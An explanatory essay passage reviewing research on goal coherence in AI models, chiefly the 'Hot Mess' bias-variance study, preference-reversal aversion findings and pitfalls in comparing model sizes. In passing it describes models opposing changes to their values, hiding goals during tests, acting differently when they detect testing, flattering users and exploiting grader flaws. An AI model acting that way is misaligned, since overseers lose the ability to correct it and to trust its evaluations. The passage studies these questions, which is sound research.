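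Mazeika and colleagues later found a similar trend in attitudes to value change. They measured how much each model valued hypothetical futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. Part of this trend could come from noise in the measurements. If a small model answers almost at random, its fitted utilities are unreliable, so the measured strength of its preferences will correlate only weakly with its opposition to changing them. The small model would then seem more willing to change than a larger model with the same attitude.

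More capable models expressed a stronger aversion to power gained through physical force, but the attitudes they expressed to other kinds of power didn't change consistently with ability. This doesn't look like a general increase in the desire for power.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how inconsistently models respond to the same question. The researchers tested recent frontier models on a set of the questions from Perez and colleagues, asking each question 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt at one question about being disconnected. A single answer can therefore be a poor guide to a model's goals, even when it sounds definite.

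### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving unpredictably. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. If it is 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. If it is close to 1, nearly all the model's error comes from inconsistency.

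The table shows an invented example with four possible answers, of which A is correct. It uses one of the paper's measures, in which the error is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

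The model in the last row is right nine times out of ten, yet it has the highest error-incoherence, because all its errors are departures from its usual answer. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become less reliable.

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, using MMLU questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it tended to rise, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy.

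This is a better comparison of sizes than the studies of preferences because it uses one model family. But the results can depend on how errors are spread over the questions. Suppose two models each answer 90% of their attempts at 100 questions correctly. If one gives the same wrong answer 10% of the time on every question, its error-incoherence is 0.9. If the other always gives the same wrong answer to ten questions and gets the rest right, its error-incoherence is 0. As models improve on easy questions, they may stop making occasional slips and be left with a few questions they always get wrong. That would lower their error-incoherence without requiring any change in their goals. Some of the remaining questions could even have incorrect official answers, which the paper's calculations don't account for.

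### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

In the same paper, Hägele and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the idea of a learned optimizer. They trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They then started each network from 4,096 positions and let it take 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the lowest point, and variance measured how widely the end points were spread.

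Larger networks ended closer to the target. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error came from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably.

This is useful evidence about one step in the argument for shared goals. It suggests that even after a larger network has learned what to aim for, its planning skill may limit how consistently it gets there. But the training examples all came from a program with a single objective, so the experiment can't show whether the networks would develop one goal or several if training allowed either.

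### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Error-incoherence rose more consistently with the length of a model's reasoning than with its size on science questions, software tasks, and the questions about AI risk. In the Qwen3 family, the relationship between reasoning length and error-incoherence was almost the same at every model size.

Part of the explanation is that models reason for longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues tried to remove this effect by comparing different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more incoherent errors, although accuracy was similar. But a model might reason for longer on attempts where it happens to be less certain, so the comparison doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the incoherence. Instructing the models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

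Hägele and colleagues argue that small variations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When they averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file usually can't repeat the action and average the results. A large model that reliably pursues a single goal on a short task might therefore pursue it inconsistently on a long one.

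### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper and its publicity blur the difference between this technical measure and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". In everyday use, an incoherent agent's actions work against each other or don't form a sensible plan. A model can have a high share of inconsistent errors and still be extremely effective, because the share doesn't depend on how many errors it makes.

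Critics also objected that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small model may give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time because it has learned a false fact, not because it has a different goal. A model that hides its goal during tests would be misclassified in the opposite direction, because it could answer correctly every time and show no bias until it had an opportunity to act on that goal.

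These objections are strongest against using the results to predict whether very capable AI will pursue a harmful goal. They don't undermine the narrower finding that larger models' errors aren't always more consistent, which is some evidence against the view that size alone makes a model reliably pursue one objective.

Hägele and colleagues qualify their conclusion by dividing bias into two parts. The first is the difference between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the difference between that objective and what its developers intended. As a model becomes more capable, the first part and the variance may shrink toward zero, but the second part would remain because it comes from a badly chosen reward. Larger models could therefore exploit any flaws in their graders more consistently. Measuring the size of the bias wouldn't show whether they do this because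 they seek high scores in general or because they have learned a separate trick for each grader.

### Consistency within a task and between tasks

Error-incoherence measures how consistently a model behaves across attempts at the same task. Suppose a model always flatters people who show it their poems and always gives blunt criticism of their software. Its error-incoherence could be zero even though it has learned opposite ways of treating users. A model could have a thousand such rules and still respond to each request the same way every time.

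Conversely, a model could have one goal and vary its behaviour. A model with the goal of keeping users in a conversation might tell a joke in one attempt and ask a personal question in another. In competitive games such as poker, players often have to vary their actions to avoid becoming predictable. Researchers can recognize the shared goal only by looking at what the different actions achieve.

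To compare models of different sizes, researchers could infer each model's preferences from half of its tasks and use them to predict its behaviour in the other half. They could then test whether these predictions improve faster with size than predictions from separate rules do. Brown and Young made such predictions within their mazes, but their agents performed the same kind of action every time. A test of unified motives would need tasks in which the same goal requires quite different actions.

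### How comparisons between sizes can mislead

A larger model may recognize more often than a smaller one that it is being tested, which can make its motives seem either more or less unified. If it behaves as it thinks the testers want in every task, its motives will seem more unified. If it suspects that an easy way to cheat is a trap, it may avoid cheating and seem less interested in its score than it is.

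Making a test more realistic can reduce this problem, and researchers can also check whether models respond to the consequences it describes. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did worse work for harmful causes, which makes it less likely that they treated every promised outcome as fictional. But harmful words could trigger a trained reaction even in a model that treats the story as fictional.

Differences in training are harder to remove. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, 3.1 and 3.3 releases. Comparing their coherence would show how much it can change when size stays the same. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of newer data or more extensive fine-tuning for that of size.

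Even models from one family may have learned their behaviour differently. For example, a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. The small model could then reproduce the larger model's consistent preferences without having developed them itself, which would hide a real effect of size. To avoid this, researchers would have to train models of every size on the same data with the same methods. As with emergent misalignment, they would also have to compare the models at the same level of performance.
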